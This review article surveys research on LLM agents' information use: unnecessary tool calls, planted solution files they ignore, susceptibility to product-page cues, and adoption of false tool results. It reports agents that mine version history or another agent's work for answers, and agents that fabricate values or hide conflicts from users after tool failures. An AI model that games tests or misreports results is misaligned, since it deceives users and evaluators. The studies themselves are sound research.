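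The researchers tested six Qwen3 and Llama models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. When the prompt offered tools without advice on using them, each model made between about 2,100 and 4,400 calls on 2,250 single-step tasks. Of these tasks, 750 were easy ones that models can mostly solve unaided, yet Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on them and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482.

Telling the models to use tools only if necessary changed very little. Telling them that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly reduced calls, including ones the models needed. Accuracy fell by 6.3 points on easy tasks, with 0.55 fewer calls per task, and by 11.1 points on hard tasks, with only 0.35 fewer calls per task.

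Sun and colleagues also asked the models to reason, before acting, about whether they needed a tool. This prevented some unnecessary calls, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote that it would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call.

The researchers next looked in the models' internal states for information about whether a task needs a tool. They had each model attempt every task without tools, and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. They used a linear probe to predict these labels from the internal state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe's AUC was between 0.89 and 0.96, far above the 0.5 of random guessing.

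They used the probe to guide the models. If it predicted that a model could manage alone, the researchers started the response with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise they started it with a sentence about needing a tool. The model wrote the rest and could still do the opposite. Averaged over the six models, this cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, but the effect on accuracy varied widely between models. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 69.7% in Llama-3.1-8B and hardly changed in Qwen3-1.7B.

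The method also reduced searches on ordinary question-answering tests, though its advantage over prompting was less clear there. On 250 HotpotQA questions, Qwen3-4B made 802 searches by default and answered 26.0% correctly. With the probe, it made 404 searches and answered 28.8% correctly, a gain of seven questions. But a prompt that made tool use mandatory reduced searches further, to 367, without lowering accuracy.

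### Needs that differ between models

The same question can require a tool for one model and not for another. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore had each model answer every question ten times without tools. They counted a tool as unnecessary only if all ten answers were correct. They then gave the model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether it called the tool. The questions were 4,000 arithmetic problems and the 817 factual questions in TruthfulQA.

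The models' calls often failed to match their needs. The mismatch was between 26.5% and 54.0% in arithmetic and between 30.8% and 41.8% on factual questions:

| Model | Arithmetic, needless call | Arithmetic, missing call | Factual, needless call | Factual, missing call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% | 23.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 15.9% |
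| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0% | 39.0% | 12.7% | 20.1% |

These results qualify the finding that agents overuse tools by default. Llama-3.1-8B made far more calls than necessary on When2Tool, but here it failed to use the calculator on about three quarters of the problems where it needed one. Qwen3-8B called tools too often for arithmetic and too rarely for factual questions. Telling agents to use fewer tools would help in some of these cases and hurt in others.

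The definition of necessity is strict, because a problem counts as needing a tool if the model fails it even once in ten runs without one. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten runs, yet a perfect calculator would raise its accuracy on that problem by only five percentage points. The share of problems that count as needing a tool also rises with the number of runs. For the arithmetic problems, it averaged 26.2% after five runs and 34.7% after fifteen.

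The mismatch rate also weights both kinds of error equally, although a missing tool call can produce a wrong answer and a needless one may waste only a fraction of a second. Under this measure, an agent that never called a tool would have scored better than the real agent in seven of the eight combinations of model and subject, even though never calling a tool would be a poor policy for anyone who needs correct arithmetic.

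### Do models know when they need a tool?

Both studies describe their models as having information that they don't act on. Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. For each question they gave Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, they then compared whether the model needed a tool, what the first probe predicted, and whether the model called one. In by far the largest group of errors, the probe correctly predicted whether a tool was needed, but the model made the wrong choice about calling one. The researchers conclude that most mismatches arise between recognising whether a tool is needed and acting on it, which they call a "knowing-doing gap".

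They also found that the two probes' directions were nearly at right angles in the last layers at the end of the prompt, just before the model produces its first token. The same was true of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. This is consistent with a failure to pass information about need on to the action. But it may partly reflect the mismatch itself, because probes trained on two labels that often differ tend to find different directions.

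The first probe was useful on new questions. Cheng and colleagues forced a call when it predicted a need and blocked the call otherwise. The table compares the resulting mismatch with the agent's own decisions and with the share of questions that needed a tool, which is the mismatch an agent would have if it never made a call. (This share covers all the questions, while the other two columns cover only those held back for testing.)

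| Model and subject | Agent's own decisions | Never calling | Following the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 14.4% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 30.5% | 26.3% | 19.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 40.6% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 28.7% | 27.9% | 15.9% |

Removing the calculator would have achieved most of Qwen3-8B's improvement in arithmetic. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe did much better than a fixed rule, so the model's internal states contained useful information about individual questions.

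This still does not show that the model knows it needs a tool. The researchers trained the first probe on labels of whether a tool was needed, but they did not train the model to act on those labels. Any reasonably accurate classifier would therefore tend to be right where the action was wrong, and most of the errors would appear to come from the action.

The probe may also be detecting how difficult a question looks, rather than the model's assessment of its own ability. A sum with thirty terms looks harder than one with two, and a network can represent that difference without representing its own chance of success. Consistent with this, the signal was weaker on factual questions, where the wording reveals less about the difficulty. In Llama-3.1-70B, the probe's correlation with actual need was at least 0.4 at 86% of the positions tested in arithmetic, but at only 40% on factual questions.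 Sun and colleagues' probe showed a similar drop, to an AUC between 0.67 and 0.80, when they applied it to ordinary question-answering tests without retraining.

Sun and colleagues tested the difficulty explanation by training a second probe only to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. At one setting, the original probe led to 84.8% accuracy with 0.456 calls per task, while the difficulty probe led to 82.2% with 0.469. This suggests that labels based on a particular model's failures add information beyond task difficulty. But the second probe also had fewer training examples and none of medium difficulty, and Sun and colleagues say the result does not rule out surface cues. Comparing the probe with a classifier that receives only the text of the question would help test for them.

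The same doubt remains after the interventions. Cheng and colleagues reversed most wrong decisions by pushing the internal state along the direction that predicted a call, so that direction can influence the action. They did not test the direction that predicted a need for one in this way, and they describe the evidence for it as correlational, so the usual limits of probes apply to it.

Models were poor at predicting whether they needed a tool. When Cheng and colleagues asked them whether one was necessary, the correlation between their answers and actual need was at most 0.23, and Llama-3.1-8B said a tool was unnecessary for every factual question. Asking also changed what the models did next. Qwen3-8B changed its decision about whether to call the calculator on 49% of the arithmetic problems, and its new decisions contradicted its answers only 2% of the time.

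*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) suggests a different reason that agents decide badly, which is overconfidence. Models were offered a series of coding jobs that earned $1 for success and lost $1 for failure. For each job, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. Every model overestimated its chances, but its decisions were approximately rational given those estimates. After failing, some models, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, learned to accept fewer jobs, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

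Such overconfidence would make an agent undervalue information. If a model is right 60% of the time but estimates 90%, a perfect tool will appear to improve its accuracy by 10 percentage points when it would really improve it by 40. The error would then be in the agent's estimate rather than in how it acts on that estimate. However, the two accounts may apply to different situations. Barkan and colleagues asked for an estimate and a decision together, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that a model tends to act consistently with an assessment it has just written, but an agent working on an ordinary task may not write one.

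An agent's estimate of its chance of success does not necessarily become more accurate as it works. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models after every tool call how likely they were to fix a software problem. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. An agent that grows more confident in a failing solution has less reason to run another check.

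### Asking for clarification

A user's request may lack something that no search can supply, such as the date of a flight. The agent then has to choose between calling a tool, asking the user and declining. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats this choice as a single decision and also tests what happens afterwards. With Qwen3-8B, editing the model's internal state scored slightly higher than prompting on the first decision (42.0% against 40.5%), but only 16.25% on the follow-up, compared with 24.5% for prompting.

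An intervention can therefore make an agent choose the right kind of action more often without helping it complete the task. For a question to be useful, the agent has to recognise that something is missing, ask for the right thing and use the reply. Liu and colleagues recommend measuring recognition, selection and use separately for all epistemic actions. The low scores in Cai and colleagues' test come from a fairly small model, so we can't infer from them how often the strongest current agents ask when they should.

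Some researchers apply the value-of-information rule directly to the questions an agent asks the user. Cai and colleagues describe a method by Suri and colleagues that estimates how uncertain the agent is about the details a tool requires, chooses an informative question and determines when to stop asking. Another method weighs the expected benefit of a question against the user's effort in answering it.

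### How stronger models pay for information

Most of the experiments on tool necessity used small or medium-sized models. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, tested larger commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in a game where getting more information uses a specified amount of energy. The agent has to collect three keys on a grid and leave through a door, but it normally sees only the 5-by-5 area around it. It can use energy to widen its view for one step or to reveal hidden cells nearby. It can also probe special tiles whose rules the prompt does not explain. Observations are sometimes wrong, and conditions change during the game.

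GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash gathered most of their information in the first few steps and then mainly moved. This makes some sense, because information gathered early can improve more decisions. But hazards spread and the environment shifted every 25 steps, which made old observations less reliable and could have justified looking again. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka did not calculate the best amount of information to gather, so their results cannot show whether the agents gathered too little.

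GPT-5 mini gathered the most information early on. On the largest grid, its wins took 42 steps on average, compared with 53 to 85 for the other three models. But it won only 30% of its games there, while Gemini 3 Pro won 38%. The averages leave out lost games, so GPT-5 mini's may be lower partly because it won shorter games. In a separate test, it revealed cells more often when more of the grid was hidden, from an average of 0 times per game to 2.6.

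The game specifies what the agent needs to find out, but agents in more open settings may look for information for other reasons. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a cybersecurity test seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

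## What do agents overlook or overweight in information they already have?

An agent can make little use of helpful information in its context or rely on misleading information. Researchers measure these errors by planting information they know to be helpful or misleading, such as a complete solution to the agent's task or a search result with a false answer.

### Solutions that agents find and ignore

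Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in three standard tests for agents. Agents complete command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, edit code to resolve real bug reports in SWE-Bench Verified, and do everyday jobs in simulated apps, such as managing emails, in AppWorld. In the first two, the researchers put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, they added a command to the app's help text, with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

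A run counted as finding the solution if the file or command appeared in the agent's context, and as using it if the agent then issued any command that referred to it. An agent can find the solution without using it because the agent usually learns only that the solution exists. It still has to open the file or call the command, but that single easy action provides the whole answer, so its value of information is very high.

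The table gives the rates for three models, each with ten attempts per task. The third is a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the researchers fine-tuned on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench.

| Test | Model | Found solution | Used solution | Used it when found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 63% |
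| Terminal-Bench | Command A | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 18% |
| SWE-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 11% |
| SWE-Bench | Command A | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | Command A | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% |

The most extreme case is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It received the AppWorld help text in 97.54% of runs but called the solution command in only 0.53%. Its success rate there therefore rose only slightly with the planted solutions, from 40.5% to 43.1%. On Terminal-Bench, where it used them more often, its success rate rose from 44.5% to 55.9%.

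Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents lack "environmental curiosity", the ability to recognise and investigate relevant but unexpected observations. The rates vary too much between tests to support this as a general conclusion. On Terminal-Bench, two of the three models used most of the solutions they found. AppWorld may be an especially hard case because the command appears in a list of app names. In one transcript, gpt-oss-120b listed "solution" alongside Gmail and Spotify, then moved on to the phone app, which its task required.

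### What changes the rate of use

More reasoning made the agent use discovered solutions more often on two of the tests. As gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort increased from low to medium to high, its use of discovered solutions on Terminal-Bench rose from 17.65% to 36.68% to 45.69%. On SWE-Bench, the share of all runs that used the solution rose from 0.78% to 17.42%. On AppWorld, use stayed near zero.

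The prompt also affected how often agents used the solution. With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b used it in 23.1% of Terminal-Bench runs. Telling the agent to explore before starting raised this to 29.3%, and telling it to investigate every file it discovered raised it to 37.1%. The Terminal-Bench results in the table come from the last prompt, so in most runs the agent did not use a file that its instructions had told it to examine. The same prompt also gave the highest success rate on the original test without planted solutions, 44.5% compared with 40.0% for the basic prompt.

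Giving the agent an extra tool had the opposite effect. On SWE-Bench, Engländer and colleagues compared agents that had only a command line with agents that also had a dedicated file editor, using two models in two harnesses. Adding the editor reduced the use of discovered solutions in all four comparisons, by about half in one harness but by much less in the other. The researchers suggest that agents with an editor start editing instead of looking around first. But the editor also improved success on the original tasks, so greater curiosity and better performance do not always go together.

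The evidence on fine-tuning is less clear. A version of Command A trained on AppWorld tasks used the AppWorld solution in 3.7% of runs, while a version trained on the broader Terminal-Bench tasks used it in 6.3%. The AppWorld version solved more tasks on the first attempt (44.2% against 34.5%), but the broader version solved slightly more at least once in ten attempts. Engländer and colleagues take this as evidence that narrow training reduces curiosity. On SWE-Bench, however, training on similar bug-fixing tasks went with more use of the solution (21.5% against 14.8%). The researchers kept only the shortest successful attempt at each training task, which may also have discouraged exploration in every version.

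Changing the file's name made almost no difference. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the file in 8.4% of runs when it was called SOLUTION.sh, and in 7.0% when its name marked it as the solution to this specific task and the file to read first.

### Did the agents suspect a trap?

Engländer and colleagues tested whether agents avoid the file because it looks like a trap or because using it would be cheating. They had a language model read what gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 wrote in the three turns after each discovery, in runs that never used the solution. The language model found no case in which an agent rejected the solution as suspicious. In 50.0% to 99.6% of these runs, depending on the model and test, the agent never mentioned the solution. In most of the rest, it mentioned the solution without planning to look at it. The agent explicitly preferred its own approach in at most 4.9% of these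 runs.

This makes it unlikely that the agents deliberately avoided the file as a trap, but it is weaker evidence that they weren't avoiding it as cheating. A model that had learned in training to leave answer keys alone might skip the file without mentioning it. The prompts also told the agents to "complete the task all by yourself". In context, this meant not asking the user for help, but it might have discouraged an agent from using someone else's solution.

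In further tests on Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b found and ran the solution file in 95.0% of runs when told to do so. This shows it could use the file, but the instruction also gave it permission. In another test, the researchers inserted a message when the agent discovered the file, asking whether any of its observations could be relevant to the task. The message didn't tell the agent to use the file, but use rose from 37.1% to 53.3%, which suggests that in many runs the agent had not considered the file.

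Most developers would prefer that an agent not use an answer key in an exam. The more practical worry is that the same agents would also overlook ordinary help, such as existing code that does part of the job.

### Stronger models

Engländer and colleagues tested only open-weight models, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with stronger ones. Reports from coding tests suggest that the strongest agents may behave very differently. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes agents on SWE-Bench that searched a project's version history for later changes containing the fix. It also cites a report by Cursor, which makes a code editor, that one frontier model found the existing fix in most of its successful attempts instead of working it out. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent running OpenAI's Codex read another agent's unfinished solution through a shared version history.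 The paper concludes that an agent with a command line and a metric to improve "will use whatever information channel is reachable".

The agents in these reports went looking for a solution, whereas Engländer and colleagues' agents came across one. The reports also don't show how often the same agents passed over something useful. But they are a good reason not to apply the AppWorld figure to current agents in general. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) also found that frontier models playing Minecraft were rapidly getting better at applying knowledge, so the larger problem was now working out what they needed to learn.

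### Prices, ratings, order and added claims

Agents can also give a cue too much influence. In shopping experiments, Cherep and colleagues measured how strongly 17 models responded to ratings, prices, product order and short promotional texts. Their software, ABxLab, edits web pages before the agent receives them. The researchers made 50 pairs of similar products and added one of ten texts, such as "This product is a best seller!", to the first product, the second or neither. They repeated the experiment with pairs that had equal ratings, then again with the prices of those pairs edited to match as well. They ran over 80,000 trials in total.

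The table gives effects in percentage points for some of the models. In a choice between two products, an effect of 60 points means the agent chooses the favoured product about 80% of the time and the other about 20%.

| Model | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Added text | Added text, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
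| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| o4 Mini | 81.2 | 12.4 | 55.5 | 8.5 | 38.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Fifteen of the 17 models significantly preferred the higher-rated product. When ratings were equal, most relied much more on price, as if they compared ratings first and used price only to break ties. The price effect disappeared when the researchers equalised the prices, so the agents were probably responding to price itself and not to something that goes with it.

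The size of a difference in rating or price had little effect on the agents' choices, which is better evidence of overweighting than the preference for good ratings and low prices itself. That preference is not an error, especially when the user has stated no preferences. In a further test, even a price difference of 100% had only a modest effect on the choice. Cherep and colleagues conclude that a small advantage is enough to trigger the preference and a larger one adds little. An agent that works this way might pay a lot more for a trivially better rating.

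Order effects are easier to judge because viewing order is unrelated to product quality. When two products had equal ratings and prices, order significantly affected 13 of the 17 models, usually in favour of the second product. This may do little harm when the products are equally good, but GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first product by 88.8 points even when ratings and prices differed, so it would usually buy the worse product if that came first.

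The most effective text claimed that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site. The second most effective was "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which is a real discount, so responding to it is reasonable. The endorsement would also be useful evidence if it were true, but the agents saw it only on the product page, and a seller could write the same sentence about anything. When ratings and prices were left unmatched, the texts shifted people's choices by 9.9 points on average. Eight of the 17 models responded more strongly than people did, five of them with effects of at least 30 points, and the other nine responded less strongly.

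Cherep and colleagues then described the user's preferences to six of the models. When the prompt said the user did not trust expert recommendations, the added texts had almost no effect. When it said the user highly valued such recommendations, the agents followed the texts almost every time and largely stopped responding to price and rating. Users can therefore change what drives the choice with a single sentence, but the agents treat a preference as all-or-nothing instead of weighing it against other considerations. The experiments cover one shop and mostly pairs of products, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

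### Product pages adapted to machines

If a few words can influence an agent's purchase, sellers have a reason to find them. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, looked for signs of such wording in over six million product listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. They define a mecha-nudge as a change in how choices are presented that systematically influences AI agents without making the choice materially harder for people. Sellers may make such changes without intending to, by copying listings that do well.

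They had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select each listing, then trained a smaller model to predict those decisions with and without the listing's text. For a listing $x$ and a decision $y$, the information that the text provides is

$$\log_2 p(y \mid x) - \log_2 p(y)$$

where the first probability comes from the model that receives the text and the second from the one that does not. If the text raises the predicted probability of the actual decision from 0.5 to 0.8, it provides about 0.68 bits.

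After ChatGPT's release, the average rose by 0.143 bits, over 40% of the largest possible increase. A study with human participants found little or no change in how much people learned from the listings. Frey and Ethayarajh found no such rise in a comparison set of regulated text and report that the spread of AI-written listings cannot explain the result.

The measure shows that listings became better predictors of an agent's decision. It does not show that agents became more likely to buy, because a listing that made rejection more predictable would also score higher. The data are observational, so they cannot establish that sellers were responding to AI agents.

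### Wrong results from tools

False information can also come from a tool that the agent chose to call. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the results of three tools and measured how often the false content appeared in the final answers of 14 models.

| Tool | Alteration | False content adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible wrong answer | 68.0% |
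| Web search | Invented name or implausible number | 36.9% |
| Web search | Answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% |
| Document summaries by another model | Main claim replaced | 40.1% |
| Document summaries by another model | False claim added | 27.3% |
| Code for arithmetic | Wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% |
| Code for arithmetic | Wrong by a factor of about 2 to 101 | 24.5% |

The unrelated answers included search results that named "11" as the chancellor of Germany. Yang and colleagues also found that, under the first alteration of each tool, models adopted the false content even on questions they could answer correctly without the tool. They did so in 56.4% of cases for search, 26.8% for summaries and 33.5% for arithmetic. On a subset of the search questions, the stronger models GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the plausible wrong answer about half the time.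 The rate was 33.3% to 40.0% on questions they had answered correctly without a tool.

Relying on a tool is often sensible, even for an agent that could have found the answer alone. Suppose a model gets 85% of sums right unaided, while a code tool is right 99.9% of the time. If they disagree and their errors are independent, the odds that the tool is right are 0.999 × 0.15 to 0.001 × 0.85, or about 176 to 1. An agent that has only had reliable tools should therefore accept most surprising results. But it should doubt a result that has the wrong sign or is a hundred times too large. It could then test the tool on a sum with a known answer. That test would have exposed the fault here, because the researchers altered every number the tool printed.

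Some agents became suspicious but still gave the wrong answer. When two Qwen reasoning models adopted a false arithmetic result, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of cases and contained the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2%. Across the search and arithmetic tasks, only 4.2% of final answers that repeated false content included a warning to the user. An agent might keep the tool's answer because it trusts the tool, but that doesn't explain why it fails to tell the user about a conflict it has just written about.

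Telling agents to check conflicting results with further tool calls reduced their adoption of false results by about 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on the tool, and hardly affected accuracy when the results were correct. Fine-tuning on examples that included resisting false search results was less reliable, lowering adoption in one model and raising it in two.

### Values that no tool returned

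Sometimes a tool returns nothing the agent can use. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts such as the balance of a fictional bank account, forced it to call the relevant tool and made sure the tool never supplied the value. Their main analysis covers 688 requests. When a typical operator's prompt told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, 14.10% of responses misled the user. Of these 97 responses, 96 stated an unsupported value and one blamed a nonexistent policy or limitation. Without that instruction, 10.17% of responses were misleading.

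The rate depended mainly on whether the tool reported its own failure. When the tool returned an error status, the model never misled the user under the operator's prompt. When the status was "ok" but the value was unusable, the rate was 45.3% for values replaced by "[REDACTED]", 23.3% for corrupted values and 8.1% for empty results. These rates combine responses that invented a value with responses that repeated the unusable content as if it were the answer. Repeating it, as in "The balance is [REDACTED]", is much less likely to deceive anyone than inventing a balance.

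Sethi and colleagues cut the rate of this problem from 14.10% to 0.87% by requiring the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer. Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a way to report failure, reduced the rate only to 6.54%. This suggests that the model often answered because its instructions described no alternative. The test contained only failed calls, so it did not measure how often the extra line would make a model reject a good result.

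Most of the evidence comes from one fairly old model, and a larger model from the same family served as the judge. Three other models also fabricated more often under the operator's prompt than under the neutral one.

### Could one habit explain both errors?

Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents learn in training to fetch the information their plan calls for and then act on it. Agents learn from successful attempts, in which tool results almost always fit the plan, so they gain little by following up surprises or doubting results. This habit could lead an agent to overlook a solution it was not looking for, accept a false number it had requested, and state a bank balance when the next step called for one.

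Some evidence fits this account. gpt-oss-120b made both errors: it almost never used the AppWorld solution, but it adopted 77.2% of plausible false search answers and 58.0% of the smaller arithmetic errors. More reasoning reduced both errors in some tests. It made gpt-oss-120b more likely to use planted solutions, and the reasoning versions of two Qwen models adopted fewer false results than the standard versions. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tested how thoroughly agents explore when they have no task, and it also concludes that rewards for completing tasks encourage narrow behaviour at the expense of exploration.

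The promotional texts fit the account less well, because the shopping agents had not requested them either. Their influence could be explained by training, since such texts are common on the shopping pages in a model's training data and the agent may have learned to use them. But the account predicts very little if every result can be explained by some habit.

A rival explanation is misplaced confidence. *ACCORD* (2026), which examined failed runs by GPT-5-mini, argues that agents don't look when they are confident about what they would find. An agent sure of its own plan would therefore have no reason to open a solution file. If this is right, agents should also adopt false results less often when they already know the answer. They did so to some extent with search and summaries, but hardly at all with arithmetic, where the adoption rate was 33.5% on problems the models could solve alone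 and 35.5% overall.

Agents may instead have learned to treat answer keys as off limits and tool results as authoritative. If so, explicit permission to use any file should greatly increase their use of planted solutions, even if the prompt doesn't mention a solution. Or the file name may have too little influence because of where it appears in a long context, in which case moving it to the end of the listing should help.

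A direct test of the habit account would show an agent the same statement either as the result of its own request or as something it came across. If the habit matters, agents should rely more on the statement when they requested it, whether it is true or false. Yang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on six models. The agents adopted 40.2% of false arithmetic results when these came from their own tool calls, but 1.8% when the user supplied them. The corresponding rates were 75.4% and 77.4% for search, and 39.0% and 36.7% for summaries. Making the request therefore seems to matter for arithmetic but not for search or summaries, although the two conditions also differed in whether the agent had access to the tool.

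Researchers could also train two copies of a model on the same tasks, adding useful surprises and occasional tool errors to one copy's environment. If habits from training cause both errors, that copy should make both less often, including on unfamiliar tasks. Engländer and colleagues tried three similar kinds of fine-tuning, including one that removed and restored files mid-task, and none increased the use of planted solutions. This is evidence against a habit that a little extra training can undo, but not against one formed over much longer training. The coding agents that seek out leaked fixes might have learned the opposite habit because it earned rewards, but outsiders would need access to their training records to check this.

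## Do the reasons an agent gives name what drove its choice?

Asking an agent why it bought a kettle takes much less work than rerunning it with edited prices and ratings, but the answer is useful only if it tends to agree with what such experiments find. Language models' reports of how much weight they give particular attributes in particular choices are partly accurate, and training can improve them. Their reports about broad tendencies, such as how impulsive they are, predict their behaviour much less accurately.

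### Naming the most important attribute

In Freedman and Toni's experiments on drugs, policies and software, the language models also had to name the most important attribute for each choice, in a line such as "A. Safety." The researchers tested four language models, each with and without a thinking mode, in which it reasons before answering. A logistic model fitted to the choices correctly predicted 80.4% of new ones, but the attribute a language model named matched the most influential one inferred from the logistic model only 61.0% of the time.

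A blind guess among four attributes would match the inferred leading driver 25% of the time. A harder baseline to beat is an agent that knows only which option it chose and names at random an attribute on which that option is better. By a rough calculation, it would match about half the time. The fitted model predicts the choice correctly in about 80% of cases. In those cases, the random pick would match about 60% of the time, because the chosen option is often better on only one or two attributes. When the model predicts the wrong option, the inferred driver supports the option the agent rejected, so the pick cannot match. The overall rate is therefore about 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48.

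Those wrong predictions also mean that even an agent that always named an attribute in favour of its own choice would match at most about 80% of the time. The models matched 61.0% of the time, a little over a third of the way from the rate for an uninformed pick to that maximum.

Making a choice did not seem to help the models identify what drove it. In separate conversations, Freedman and Toni showed each model the same two options and asked it to score how decisive each attribute was, without choosing between them. The highest-scoring attribute on which the options differed matched the inferred driver 61.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as the reason the models gave when they chose.

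Thinking mode made a larger difference. The table averages the results over drugs, policies and software.

| Model | Choices predicted, no thinking | Choices predicted, thinking | Reason matched, no thinking | Reason matched, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 85.5% | 69.5% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.6% | 80.2% | 47.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.4% | 81.5% | 60.3% | 69.0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 77.1% | 65.3% | 56.3% | 43.6% |

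In three of the models, thinking raised the match between stated reasons and what drove the choices by 9 to 16 percentage points. Ministral is a poor test of thinking because its thinking and non-thinking settings are separately trained versions of the model. Its thinking version also made less predictable choices, which lowers the highest match it could reach. As a share of that maximum, its match fell only from 73% to 67%.

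### When the report and the fitted model disagree

The inferred driver is an estimate, so if it doesn't match the agent's stated reason, the fitted model could be wrong rather than the agent. Freedman and Toni tried two other kinds of statistical model and got the same driver as with the original in 92.5% of cases with one and 95.8% with the other. So the result doesn't depend much on the exact formula, though all three models could share an error.

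Mismatches were more common when the two largest contributions to a choice were similar in size. The agent named an attribute other than the largest contributor in 42.0% of cases when the two were nearly equal, and in 11.0% when they were furthest apart. The largest contributor is defined here relative to the option the agent actually chose. But a large gap often means that only one attribute favours that option, which also makes the right answer easier to guess.

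Freedman and Toni tested this more directly by editing the options. They took 314 cases in which the named attribute and the inferred driver differed, and removed each in turn. Removing the inferred driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. Equalising each attribute instead gave similar rates, 59.6% for the inferred driver and 30.6% for the named attribute. The fitted model was therefore better than the agent at identifying the more influential attribute. The named attribute often mattered too, but chance probably accounts for some of the changes. When the order of presentation could vary, two answers to the same problem agreed on the choice only 73.3% of the time.

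### Preferences that common sense cannot supply

Most people would guess that efficacy matters in a drug, and a language model could make the same guess without knowing anything about its own decisions. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ruled this out by giving models arbitrary preferences. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 characters, each of whom faced one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo. Each character had five randomly drawn attribute weights between −100 and 100 and chose the option with the higher total

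$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i o_i$$

where $\omega_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that different units are comparable. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The training data contained 50 choices per character but never mentioned the weights.

The researchers used 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights the models had learned. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, they presented a choice and asked the model only to report how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The model made no choices in these conversations, so it could not infer its preferences from its own answers.

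The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with the actual ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
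| Native preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models had only common sense to go on, and their reports had almost no accuracy, so fine-tuning on choices must have made the later reports more accurate. After that fine-tuning, the reports accounted for 25% to 29% of the variation in the actual weights, calculated by squaring the correlation between the two. This rose to about 55% after training on accurate reports. The researchers used the correct weights of half the characters for that training and tested the models on the other half, so the models couldn't succeed by memorising the answers.

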